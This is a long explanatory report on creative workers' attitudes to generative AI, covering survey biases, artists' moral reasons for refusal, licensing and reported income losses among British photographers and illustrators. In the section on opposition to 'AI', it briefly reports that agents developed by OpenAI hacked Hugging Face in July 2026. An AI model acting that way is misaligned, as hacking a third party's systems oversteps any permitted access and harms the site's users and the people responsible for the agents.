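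This split partly explains how artists manage to refuse. Freelancers can choose their clients, and one illustrator described having a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom came partly because the illustrator did not use generative AI. Salaried artists have to argue with a manager instead. An illustrator and animator told the researchers that they and their managers often avoided discussing the topic directly, to prevent tension.

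Some artists also refuse AI by changing how they use software. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's programs, fearing that clients' work would be used to train AI models. A graphic designer had not updated Photoshop for a long time and kept having to turn off new features. Avoiding AI takes these artists continuing effort because software companies keep adding it to programs the artists already own.

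Some artists avoid AI to protect their careers as well as on principle. A scientific illustrator and concept artist said that being caught with AI art was "a death sentence" for an illustrator in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist them immediately. Another artist, who had seen others falsely accused of using AI, now records the making of most pieces as proof. Such fears may also discourage some people from admitting to occasional use in a survey that verifies their professional identities.

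In the same survey, 57% of artists said generative AI had reduced their individual power to negotiate, and 6% said it had increased it. Fewer, 33%, said clients or bosses now wanted work sooner, while 65% said the expected time for a job had not changed. Seventeen percent were positive about the future of their careers. An illustrator and traditional printer said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers, who cared about handmade things.

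SNAAP's respondents described similar pressures in a short documentary about the survey. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*, a client asked one artist to recreate an AI-generated image in her own style, and someone told another to "get over it" when she expressed hesitation. Others in the film embraced AI as a tool.

The SNAAP results also suggest that graduates' use of AI depends as much on the kind of work they do as on their attitude to it. Creative Bloq reports that graduates whose jobs already relied on digital tools were more likely to use AI. An architect used it to turn drawings into 3D models, and a graphic designer used it to extend small images into large backdrops. A creative director's advertising agency had a specialist to keep up with the technology and teach colleagues, which few freelancers could afford. SNAAP's researchers ask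 who has the time, trust and training to make AI useful. Low use in some trades may reflect a lack of time, trust or training, or of any task to use AI for, and have little to do with ethics.

### Why younger creatives are less enthusiastic

The youngest adults in Adobe's survey were among the least enthusiastic about AI. In the United States, 39% of creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about it, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. Among independent creators, the figures for the same age groups were 39% and 63%, and 73% of those aged 45 and over were excited. Adobe concludes that the youngest adults are consistently the least excited, but its chart appears to show a lower figure, 32%, for professionals aged 55 and over. Enthusiasm among professionals therefore seems to rise and then fall with age.

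Adobe published some of the reasons that 18- to 24-year-olds gave for resisting AI. Several were about consent, with respondents disliking AI "stealing" other artists' work or finding it disrespectful to art. Others wanted to develop their own abilities. One enjoyed learning through mistakes and felt that AI often skipped the process where most of their growth happened. Another compared editing by hand to a quiet conversation with the image. A few gave practical reasons, such as being comfortable with their existing tools, and one respondent's employer did not allow AI.

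Adobe gave no counts, so these answers don't show which reason is most common. Among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, the wish to learn without help was just as common as ethical objection, and it may matter more for beginners in any field. Only 18% of American professionals with one or two years' experience used AI daily, compared with 47% of those with six to nine years. Adobe suggests that people are more comfortable with AI once they feel secure in their craft. It is equally possible that beginners fear losing the simple jobs they would have learned from. Adobe's data can't distinguish between these explanations, or between youth and inexperience.

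A companion report, Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, describes people entering the profession as using AI more broadly than working creatives, some of whom exclude it from parts of their work. This is somewhat at odds with the low daily use among beginners, though someone could use AI for many kinds of task without using it every day. People still trying to enter a profession may also feel more need to show they can use the tools.

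Low enthusiasm among the young also extends beyond creative work. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Seramount of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers. Among those aged 29 and under, 58% used AI in their current roles, compared with 67% of Generation X, now in middle age. Most of these workers have no pictures in a training set, so objections about artists' consent probably don't fully explain young creatives' reluctance.

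### Who answered

Jiang and colleagues found 35 of their respondents through flyers at a convention and through trusted artists who passed the survey on. The other 343 came through social media, where the first author, a professional illustrator, invited artists in their own network to share a screening form. The form checked that people were professionals but did not ensure they were typical of the profession. About two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+, a far higher proportion than among adults in general, which suggests that the invitation spread within a particular community.

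The researchers also acknowledge that announcing the survey's subject may have drawn in critics. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of a profession's 1,000 members (30%) oppose generative AI, and researchers send all 1,000 a survey. If 12% of the opponents and 3% of the others answer, the sample will have 36 opponents and 21 others, making 63% of respondents opponents. Inviting ten times as many people would produce a larger sample with the same error.

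The bias can also understate opposition. If the 300 opponents answer at 3% and everyone else at 12%, the sample contains 9 opponents and 84 others, so opponents make up about 10% of it, the same share as Adobe's Deliberate Skeptics. The same profession could therefore appear mostly against AI or overwhelmingly open to it, even if every respondent answers honestly. Nobody has published the response rates of opponents and supporters, so this example can't be used to correct either survey.

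Different response rates alone are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 99%. If opponents were 30% of a profession, they would have to answer at about 230 times the rate of everyone else to produce that figure. If they answered at four times the rate, they would have to make up 96% of the profession. Either dislike is very common among artists of this kind, or the invitation reached hardly anyone who felt differently, or both. The second is plausible because artists tend to follow people who share their views.

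Adobe, by contrast, asked no further questions of respondents who said they were not at all familiar with AI and left them out of the results. Most of these people presumably don't use AI, so excluding them raises the share of users. It probably has less effect on the share of opponents, since someone who refuses AI on principle usually knows something about it.

A more extreme case is *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a study of AI in creative work that includes a survey of 50 people. Four were negative or sceptical about AI's role in the future of creative work, 13 were positive and 14 had mixed views. Only one used no AI in their creative process. Few people who refuse to use AI are likely to take part in such a study.

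SNAAP's sample has no obvious slant of this kind, because membership of its panel of arts and design graduates has no direct connection with opinions about AI. Researchers at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew on this panel for the *National Survey of Artists*. Graduates can still ignore a survey on a subject that bores or annoys them, and a survey of graduates leaves out self-taught artists.

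The surveys also cover different occupations. SNAAP's graduates include architects and performers. Some theatre and music people in the documentary hoped AI would send audiences back to live entertainment. Adobe surveyed graphic designers, illustrators, photographers and video professionals, along with independent creators. Illustrators were the least enthusiastic of its American professionals, with 42% excited, compared with 54% of graphic designers. A sample with many illustrators will therefore look less enthusiastic about AI than one with many graphic designers.

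But occupation can't explain most of the difference. Even among the American illustrators in Adobe's survey, 34% said they used AI every day, while only 15% of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed ever used generative AI at work. How the researchers found their respondents, or what they counted as AI, must explain much of the rest.

There is also no agreed list of artists to check these samples against, and the surveys define artists differently, so their percentages describe different groups. Jiang and colleagues accepted anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any money from visual art, and three-quarters of their respondents made a living mainly from art. NORC's survey counted people with a dedicated professional practice, however they earned their living. By that definition, 18% of American adults qualify as artists or "culture bearers", according to ICPSR's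 *National Survey of Artists reveals full extent of America's creative workforce* (2025).

### What the questions measured

The questions differed across the three surveys, so one person could give the typical answer in all of them. Jiang and colleagues asked about attitudes to generative AI, while Adobe asked about AI more broadly and whether it had made work more satisfying, efficient or better. In the group Adobe calls the Pragmatic Middle, 79% were favourable about efficiency and 67% about quality. People could hold either view and still dislike the industry that makes the tools.

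The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. Researchers at DIGIT Lab, a centre at the University of Exeter, surveyed 500 British creative professionals. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 78% agreed that AI-generated work "often feels homogenised" and is less likely than human work to connect with audiences. The question combines two claims, both negative about AI, so someone who finds AI pictures repetitive but popular has no good answer. A neutral question might have asked whether AI work connects with audiences better than, worse than or about as well as human work.

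DIGIT Lab's other figures should also be read with caution. Of all respondents, 94% used AI in some part of their process, but only 52% of designers did. If the two figures measure the same thing, designers made up at most an eighth of the sample, or about 60 people, even if everyone else used AI. The finding that 81% of designers think AI dulls creativity, compared with 63% of writers and journalists, would then be based on a small group of designers. The gap between belief and behaviour was especially wide among the youngest generation of workers, two-thirds of whom used AI tools, while one in ten thought machine-made work had genuine creative value.

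Survey questions about the future tend to get gloomier answers than questions about the past. In a British study by Queen Mary University of London's QM Centre for Creative Collaboration, creative workers were more pessimistic about the effects they expected from AI than about those they had already experienced. DIGIT Lab's finding that 70% were concerned about job losses measures expectations, so it can't be compared with the 54% of artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues who said AI had already reduced their income, or with reports of lost commissions from trade bodies' members.

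Adobe's commercial interest probably affected its choice of questions and its interpretation more than its calculations. An outside firm conducted the fieldwork, and the report includes results unwelcome to Adobe, such as the 56% of Skeptics who say AI has been bad for their work. But Adobe says of the Pragmatic Middle, "They are still reachable", as a company would say of potential customers. It also concludes that many barriers to adoption are "practical rather than ideological", because people readily use AI for some tasks and not others. However, respondents were least likely to use AI when reviewing work with collaborators or clients (56%, against 86% for research), which might reflect worry about a client's reaction as easily as the nature of a meeting.

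The university researchers also had views on generative AI. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their field should study and support people who don't want to use it, and spend less effort on designing better models for artists. Their numbers deserve as much scrutiny as Adobe's, but the researchers explain their recruitment in more detail, which makes the likely direction of the bias easier to judge.

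### From 378 artists to the whole artistic community

Jiang and colleagues don't claim to represent all professional visual artists. Luccioni and LaCroix drop this caution in a later paper, from November 2026, which cites the survey's 99% and 85% figures as support for a "massive rejection of the technology as a whole by the artistic community".

The paraphrase changes the findings in several ways. It treats 378 people, most of them in the United States and reached through one illustrator's network, as "the artistic community". It turns artists who never use generative AI in their work into artists who "completely refused to use it at all". Some of them may have no use for it, and the survey question did not cover what they do outside work. It also replaces "generative AI" with "AI", although Luccioni and LaCroix mainly argue that loose use of the word "AI" confuses public debate.

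Luccioni and LaCroix also attribute the rejection to contradictory pressures on artists, who need AI to survive in corporate jobs but risk their reputations if they use it. The artists' written answers describe both pressures, but a survey taken once can't show that these pressures caused the dislike. Some artists gave up the tools for a different reason, after learning how companies had obtained the training data. A more accurate summary is that nearly all the artists in one large, self-selected and mostly North American and European sample disliked generative AI.

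### What holds across the surveys

Concern about artists' work and copyright appears in all three surveys, among both people who use AI and people who avoid it. In Adobe's Pragmatic Middle, most of whom use AI at least weekly, 92% said AI should not train on artists' work without consent. Among the Enthusiastic Converts, 68% were concerned about copyright. Some artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues cited lack of permission as their reason for stopping, and copyright was a major concern among SNAAP's interviewees.

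In Adobe's survey, 92% agreed that companies should ask permission, but we can infer little from this about how much they would give up for the principle. Agreeing is easy, and few respondents would want to argue the opposite. Strong agreement was much less common, ranging from 32% of American video professionals to 48% of illustrators. Even so, the result is hard to attribute to a hostile sample, since Adobe's respondents mostly like AI. It doesn't quite go against Adobe's interests, because the company promotes its image generator, Firefly, as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures.

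In their 2023 survey, Lovato and colleagues found that 80% of artists thought AI developers should have to disclose in detail which art they had used for training. About half did not need payment for the use of their own work. The most common answer (23%) was that the artist did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either, and 18% would have donated their work. For many of these artists, a fee would not have met the objection, because they cared about who made money from their art.

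All three surveys also fit the view that illustrators are warier of AI than most other creative workers. Adobe's figures show this directly, Creative Bloq reports the same of SNAAP's visual artists, and the many illustrators who answered Jiang and colleagues' survey were very hostile. Wary illustrators did not always fear for their profession, however. In Adobe's American sample, 17% of illustrators saw AI as a threat to it, the lowest share of the four occupations, compared with 26% of video professionals. These percentages probably count only people who strongly agreed. They suggest that illustrators object more over consent than over jobs, at least among those willing to answer Adobe. The artists who answered Jiang and colleagues were worried about both.

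The share of artists who refuse to use generative AI varies from survey to survey, as does the share who think it has harmed them. Surveys designed this way can't establish either share, but they do show that many people with serious misgivings use AI anyway.

Environmental cost is nearly absent from these results because researchers hardly asked about it. Jiang and colleagues report no question on energy or water. Adobe asked about consent and copyright, and the environment comes up only in one young respondent's quoted reply. Lovato and colleagues asked about ownership, payment, disclosure and jobs. SNAAP's respondents did raise the subject, but Hyperallergic gives a single figure, 90%, for environmental, copyright and privacy concerns together. Visual artists may therefore care about energy use as much as the game workers who named it among their main reasons for opposing AI when GDC let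 them answer in their own words.

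## Interviews with artists and writers who refuse

People who refuse generative AI usually give several reasons at once, and survey counts don't show how those reasons relate. The fullest accounts come from three small studies carried out between May 2023 and May 2024. Most of the participants were young, new to their profession or earning little from their art.

### Who took part

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 and published the results in April 2026. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and asked for people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI, but most replies were negative, so they focused on the reasons for the scepticism. Eight participants never used it, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. One of the eight who never used it was neutral about it,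 so even in this group, people who didn't use it were not always refusing it.

For *Precarity and Solidarity*, Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024) surveyed 137 people who had earned money from prose fiction, using an online questionnaire with rating scales and open-text questions in May 2024. Lamb, a queer and disabled fiction writer, recruited through writers' chat groups and a personal Bluesky account, and more than 60% of the respondents were queer and about as many were disabled. The researchers focused on the 54 who were both, and have so far analysed the written answers of 16 of them in depth. These 16 include all three of the 54 who had ever used generative AI for writing or related tasks. The 54 had a median writing income of about $700 a year, compared with $3,000 for the 75 writers in the comparison group. Of the 54, 72% expected generative AI to have a very negative effect on their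 industry, compared with 52% of the comparison group.

*Is Resistance Futile?* (Boucher, Smith and Telliel, 2024) is a study of 26 interns on an 11-week American training programme in which teams make and publish a mobile game. From May to August 2023, Boucher spent the working day with the interns, took field notes and recorded 20 interviews of about nine minutes each. The programme's director encouraged the interns to use generative AI but did not require it, so they could refuse more freely than most employees can. Ternar and colleagues included this study among the ten they combined, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings about game developers.

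Many other interview studies leave refusers out by design. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) draws on a design exercise and 45-minute interviews with 18 interaction designers, all of whom had already used generative AI in their practice. Sun, Jang and colleagues (2024) also interviewed only active users for *Generative AI in the Wild*. Two recent studies of writers include people with mixed views. *Fabula* (2026) reports writers' comments on an LLM tool for developing stories. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 writers who had preferred AI-generated text to human writing without knowing which was which.

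### Four levels of boundary

Lamb and colleagues found that fiction writers who oppose generative AI set boundaries at four levels of severity. The researchers do not yet know how common each level is.

The mildest form of refusal is trying to keep AI away from one's own work. A traditional publisher arranges the cover, audiobook, translations and advertising, so writers who want people to do this work have to negotiate for it in their contracts. Writer K wanted such terms and accepted that asking for them might end a promising career in traditional publishing. A literary agent told the researchers that AI clauses were contested in most current contracts in her genre, and some publishers will not consider them. Writers can sometimes get partial protection indirectly, such as by asking to approve the audiobook's narrator. Artists who publish their own work online have no contract to negotiate,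 so they can only withhold their work. One artist in the study by Taylor and colleagues now shares work only in person, which protects it from scrapers but also hides it from strangers who might have liked it.

At the second level, writers refuse to work with any publisher known to have used AI, even if it would use none on their book. This leaves them fewer places to sell their writing in an industry where publishers were already merging. Writer J now watches for publishers that use AI covers and said this made things harder, "given how difficult it is to get published anyway".

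Writers at the third level refuse software that contains AI features, including word processors, search engines and social media. They lose time and readers as a result. Writer R gave up programs they had relied on and social media platforms that had helped promote their work, and has to keep opting out of AI features in tools that have no substitute. Writer K stopped using Google Docs to exchange critiques with other writers but still has to use Word.

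At the most severe level, writers cut professional and social ties with anyone who is not also boycotting generative AI. The writer who described doing this did not agree to be quoted, and Lamb and colleagues do not detail the consequences. These consequences are presumably serious, because novelists depend on one another for criticism, introductions and publicity. Cutting ties also harms the people cut off, who may include colleagues whose employers expect them to use AI.

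Self-interest can explain the first level, since a writer may want a good cover, but it explains the others poorly. A writer who turns down a publisher because of another author's cover gives up income and gains nothing for their own book. Lamb and colleagues think writers do this out of solidarity with other creative workers and to avoid involvement in something they consider unethical.

### Five kinds of moral reason

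The reasons in these studies differ in what the objector thinks is wrong, and therefore in what would put it right.

The first kind is harm to others. An illustrator told Taylor and colleagues that her main concern was people using generative AI "at the expense of working artists, writers, actors". Another participant expected managers to allow two days for a job that used to take a week. The tools can also do harm when their output is bad. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in early 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-generated stories. Its editors called the stories some of the worst they had ever received, but someone still had to sort through them, and human writers had to wait. Many of the fiction writers also mentioned harm to the climate, which Lamb and colleagues did not explore because it is not specific to fiction.

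A separate complaint is that work was taken without permission, which can wrong people even if they lose nothing they can measure. Writer R, who writes furry fiction, a genre about animal characters with human traits, learned that someone had probably scraped the site that hosted their stories. They had few readers to lose, and said the only practical effect was anger at the theft. A fan artist compared unlicensed training to tracing another artist's drawing. Fan communities condemn tracing but accept the use of templates that artists have published for copying, so the objection is to ignoring what the maker wanted. *FicSim* (2025), a paper about a dataset of fan fiction, reports that writers in earlier research accused the AI community of a "complete lack of respect" for artistic work. The dataset's makers wrote to each author individually, explained the project, and included only stories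 whose authors agreed. Some fan writers will therefore say yes if asked, though they were agreeing to a research dataset for comparing stories, which is much less than training a commercial chatbot.

An embroiderer and fan fiction writer felt guilty after asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. She called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values", because companies had trained the model without people's consent and AI art had taken jobs. Her question did not take work from anyone, so her guilt makes sense only if using the product supports what the company did and so makes her complicit. A sceptic could object that one question barely helps a company, but she could answer that many small contributions add up, as they do with energy use.

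Solidarity means acting together with colleagues out of a sense of obligation to them, and it is worth more when others join in, whereas someone can avoid complicity alone by quietly not using the tools. One of the game interns expected generative AI to benefit a few companies at the expense of most artists, and hoped that enough artists and players would object to make companies avoid it. Such pressure has sometimes worked. The science fiction publisher Angry Robot proposed using AI to assess submitted manuscripts but dropped the plan in less than a week after a backlash on social media. Lamb and colleagues see these campaigns as a substitute for collective bargaining, which is not available to freelance novelists.

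The last kind of reason is that the work is worth doing oneself. Writer K said that even if AI could do part of the job better, they would not buy "a machine that would eat my ice cream for me". Several of the fiction writers said they would not want generative AI even if it let them finish books faster and raised no serious ethical problems. They often said that AI writing lacks "soul", meaning a person's conscious wish to communicate something to a reader. Writers in *Fabula* also called writing a human act, but they disagreed about text written with an LLM. Some felt it was theirs after heavy editing, while others felt it lacked an authorial voice or worried that the tool would lead a thousand people to the same story.

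Evidence that AI writes well does not undermine this reason. When the 21 writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* learned that they had preferred the AI text, some questioned their own judgement or expertise, and others pointed to the difference between how people and machines write. The fiction writers in the earlier questionnaire valued the process before anyone had tested them, so their appeal to it was not an excuse made up after losing a test. However, preferring to write one's own novels is not in itself a moral objection. It becomes one when the writer thinks that readers are owed a human author, or that a world with fewer people making things would be worse.

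Deception is a common complaint that fits none of the five. The embroiderer doesn't object to machine embroidery, partly because its makers don't pass it off as handwork. Another artist said that finding out something was AI felt more and more like being deceived. Honest labelling would address this complaint without any change to the models.

### What a licensed or efficient model would answer

Energy use can support more than one of these objections. One of the scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues would use AI tools only if desperate, because of their environmental impact. This person weighs the harm from energy use against the benefit, and should have less to object to if the tools used less energy. Someone else might accept that a single request uses little electricity and still refuse to be a customer of a company whose data centre pollutes a neighbourhood. Luccioni and LaCroix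 describe xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre that relied heavily on gas turbines installed on the site and provoked local protests and legal action over the pollution. A person who refuses xAI's products for that reason doesn't want to be complicit in the pollution. They might still refuse a more efficient model from xAI, but accept a model from a company they trusted even if it used as much energy as xAI's existing ones.

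Different people can also have different objections to unlicensed training. An illustrator whose pictures are in the dataset can object that they were wrongfully taken, while a user who has never published anything can worry about being complicit. If people then use the model to sell imitations of the illustrator's work, that also harms her.

| Reason | Would licensed training data answer it? | Would a much more efficient model answer it? |
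|---|---|---|
| Harm: jobs | No, since a licensed model can replace the same workers | No |
| Harm: climate | No | Yes, unless people use it so much more that total energy use still rises |
| Wrongful taking | Yes, if the makers could refuse | No |
| Complicity | Only if training data was the reason for distrusting the company | Only if energy use was the reason |
| Solidarity | Only if colleagues accept the licence | No, unless the boycott is about energy |
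| Worth of doing the work oneself | No | No |

Licensing would win some people over, as the game interns show. Many of them spoke well of Adobe Firefly because they believed that Adobe owned the training pictures or had open rights to them. One artist supported Firefly but was not comfortable using Midjourney beyond pre-production, the planning stage before artists make the final pictures. Another had doubts even about pre-production, because artists usually add their original ideas then. A third liked the idea of a tool trained only on their own drawings that would finish a sketch in their style. These views were based more on hope than experience, since Adobe had not yet fully released Firefly. More than two years later, Jiang and colleagues surveyed visual artists and found that only a handful had chosen to use Firefly, Photoshop's generative features or any other image generator.

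Licensing would satisfy fewer of the fiction writers. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins let some non-fiction authors choose whether to license their books for AI training, for a fee of several thousand dollars shared between author and publisher. Lamb and colleagues cautiously support such deals but suspect that most of the writers in their study would refuse one even for a considerable fee, because the writers also object to AI's "soullessness", its environmental cost and its effect on colleagues. This is an informed guess, since they had not asked the writers about such deals. Lamb and colleagues are also wary of schemes that would pay writers according to how much they had contributed to a model's output. These schemes could pay writers without asking their permission, so they would meet the demand for money but not the objection about consent.

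Creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) also cared about how companies ask for consent. They wanted a clear explanation, enough time to decide, and information about how long a company would keep their work, including after they had left the company. A licence buried in a website's terms of service would fail on most of these points. One artist told Taylor and colleagues that proper consent would make generative AI feel "a lot more ethical", but she would still worry that people might use the model to make pictures that demeaned others.

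Some objections fade without any licence. The interns who wrote code had ethical doubts at first, but stopped raising them after finding GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, useful. One said that programmers had "kind of just accepted it". Another saw code as a solution to a problem and not really as personal work. Boucher and colleagues point out that programmers already copied code they found online, so the tool fitted their existing habits. Because the interns' doubts faded when the tool worked, they were not firm ethical objections by the definition used here. The interns who made art had no comparable habit and continued to object.

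Boucher, Chen and colleagues report in *Examining the Trajectory of Early Professionals' use of Generative AI* that every team used generative AI in the programme's next summer, 2024, and that many of the pictures in the finished games came from it. None of the 2023 games had contained AI art. The artists still disliked it. One refused to make a requested change to some artwork, and the team's producer used an AI-generated placeholder until the day before the game's launch.

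The two groups of interns were too different for this to show that attitudes changed. The 2023 interns came mainly from American colleges, while the 2024 interns came from schools in the United Arab Emirates, had less experience and included far fewer trained artists. The researchers estimate that the 2024 group had about a sixth as many artists, but they assume six teams in 2023, and their original paper reports four. With four teams, the figure would be closer to a quarter. Either way, refusal may have become less visible mainly because fewer of the interns were likely to refuse.

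### Opposition to "AI" as a single thing

Luccioni and LaCroix share many of the objectors' concerns but think directing them at "AI" is a mistake. They argue that because the word has no fixed meaning, people attribute the faults of one system to another and come to imagine AI as a single agent with a will of its own.

Luccioni and LaCroix connect this to moral panic, a concept the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed in the 1970s. In a moral panic, the public fixes on a stylised villain, often a marginal group, and the outrage far exceeds the harm. Politicians and other authorities usually lead it. In the panic about AI, they argue, the people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that build it. A warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises the product's power. Protesters who attack AI as an unstoppable force therefore repeat the companies' own story and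 help raise their value.

In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" AI presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of the technology and obscured who was responsible. Because "AI" is a vague word, companies can also use the benefits of one kind of program to promote another. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mainly small predictive ones, while LLMs are driving the construction of data centres.

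They therefore want critics and researchers to name the exact tool they are discussing, and companies to disclose the energy, labour and data that went into it. They would apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright to AI companies, and write new laws for particular uses.

Writer K hates AI "as I hate Hell" and predicts that if people don't resist it, art will die and humanity soon after. Lamb and colleagues report that the queer and disabled writers they studied consider any use of any LLM to be plagiarism. The third level of boundary includes both search engines with AI summaries and novel-writing services, though these are very different programs.

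But many of the people interviewed make the distinctions that Luccioni and LaCroix ask for. Some distinguish between tools, as the interns did with Firefly and Midjourney, and others between tasks. A science fiction writer interviewed by Taylor and colleagues would never use generative AI to write her stories but has used it to look things up and to edit pitch letters. Several participants were more comfortable with private use than with use for profit. Two blamed the economic system more than the technology, and one of them said that nobody would fear replacement if artists did not need to live off their art. A cartoonist said that when companies use Midjourney instead of paying an illustrator, the problem is laziness and "not necessarily an AI problem".

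These artists and writers also reject the way AI companies describe their products. The cartoonist objected to the hype that presents AI as a substitute for human creativity, which he thought insulted both people and what is distinctive about the machines. He and others preferred the strange, glitchy pictures of the early image generators, which did not compete with artists. Many of the fiction writers think AI is useless for their work.

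One weakness in the evidence for this reply is that an hour-long interview gives people time to make distinctions they might not make on a placard or in a social media post. Luccioni and LaCroix mostly criticise placards, graffiti, press coverage and laws. They exempt copyright lawsuits, strikes and campaigns against data centres, which they regard as direct responses to real harms. An artist who avoids Midjourney because of its training data is doing much the same thing as the people who sue over it. Their argument therefore applies more to the slogans than to most of the refusals in these studies.

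A blanket refusal can also be deliberate. AI companies seldom disclose exactly what they trained on, so a rule against all generative AI is much easier to follow, and to ask of colleagues, than one that depends on each model's training data. The drawback is that these customers then treat a company that asks permission and pays for its data the same as one that doesn't.

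## Evidence on lost work and income

Many people who refuse to use generative AI do so partly because they think it is taking work from their colleagues. In Britain, roughly half of the photographers and illustrators who answered trade-body surveys in 2026 reported losing commissions to generative AI. American figures on artists' earnings show no comparable fall up to 2024. The surveys and the earnings figures cover different people, years and kinds of loss, so both could be right.

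### Photographers

In January 2026, about 600 of the 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, answered its survey on copyright and AI. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI services. The association's press release on the results, *Brave New World?* (2026), does not quote the question. The wording matters because a photographer may know that a client cancelled a shoot and used generated pictures, or may only suspect it after a regular client stops calling.

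About 348 of the 600 respondents reported losing work, but nobody knows how many of the 2,400 members who did not reply lost work too. The share for the whole association could be anywhere from 11.6% (348 of 3,000), if no other member lost work, to 91.6% (2,748 of 3,000), if every other member did. The true figure is probably well inside these limits, but the survey data are not enough to narrow them. For example, if non-respondents lost work at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be about 35%. Even at the lower limit, more than one member in nine lost a commission, provided the respondents were right about the cause.

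The trend is also hard to interpret. The share of surveyed photographers who had lost work rose from 30% in September 2024 to 58% by February 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, and was still 58% a year later. The rise came while the association was campaigning against the British government's copyright proposals. It held a meeting for members and drafted letters for them to send to their MPs, as its chief executive describes in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The campaign may have made photographers who had lost work more likely to answer the survey.

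The association's figures for money are much weaker than its figure for lost commissions. The average reported loss rose 142%, from £14,400 to £34,900. The press release described this as income being "down by 142%", but income cannot fall by more than 100%. Respondents' income actually rose by 10% that year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. Photographers could have earned more than the year before and still have missed out on £34,900, but the loss figure depends on their guesses about what they would otherwise have earned.

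Those guesses may have come from very few people. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure fits a total of £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29, so the average probably comes from about 29 photographers, and a few large losses could have raised it a lot. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) reports a loss of £104.7 million across the membership. That is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000, as if every member had lost the average amount, including those who said they had lost nothing.

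The number of commissioned images that members licensed fell by a reported 65%, from 1.8 million to 628,000. The average per person fell by 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing the totals by these averages gives about 171 people in the first year and 131 in the second, so part of the 65% fall seems to come from fewer people answering the question. A 54% drop is still large, though it is difficult to reconcile with rising income unless photographers were charging more per image or earning more from other work.

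### Illustrators

The Association of Illustrators, another British trade body, published its latest survey in November 2026. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that almost half of the respondents had lost work to generative AI. The more detailed figures below come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that draws on the British trade magazine *The Bookseller*.

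| Experience | Share of 549 illustrators |
|---|---|
| A client's brief or mood board contained AI-generated images | 62% |
| Lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% |
| A client asked them to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
| Faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| A client asked for faster delivery | 27% |

The share who had lost work was 32% in 2025, so it rose by 14 percentage points in a year. The size of this rise is uncertain because of how the association recruited respondents. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators listed changing briefs, reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI-generated images in commissioning, which are nearly the same effects that the survey measured. People who read this list before the questions may have been quicker to blame AI when they didn't hear from a client. The association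 also told people that it would use the data in campaigns and in talks with government, and that more replies would make the evidence stronger. However, it also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected at all.

The association asked people to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates, so there is no membership total to divide by and no way to calculate limits like those for the photographers.

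The illustrators' estimates of lost income are more useful than the photographers' average because they show the spread of losses. Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it, more than half had lost at least £2,500 over the past 12 months, 40% at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more. The median loss in this group was between £2,500 and £5,000. That could be several months' rent for a freelancer with a modest income, but it is much less than the photographers' average of £34,900.

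Illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group were more likely to report losing work to AI (60%) than other illustrators (36%). Marginalised illustrators might have less secure clients, do more of the work that AI can imitate, or be more likely to answer a survey when they have lost work. The published figures don't show which of these explains the gap.

### Translators, novelists and Japanese freelancers

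The Society of Authors, a British writers' body, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024 and received nearly 800 replies, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI. Clients of both professions can now get a rough equivalent of a finished piece from a machine in seconds.

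Novelists more often lose the other jobs that support their writing. In a survey of 258 published British novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through the loss of such work, and 85% expected it to do so in future, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. A novelist whose books sell as well as before can therefore still lose the income that gave them time to write.

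The figure was much lower in a survey by the Freelance League of Japan. About 12% of the manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers who responded had lost income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Of all respondents, 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. An illustrator who lost one small commission would count in the British survey but probably not in the Japanese one, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

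Five British bodies, including the two associations above, combined their own surveys in a joint report at the end of January 2026. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that more than 10,000 creators contributed to it. The joint report reuses the photographers' 58%, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

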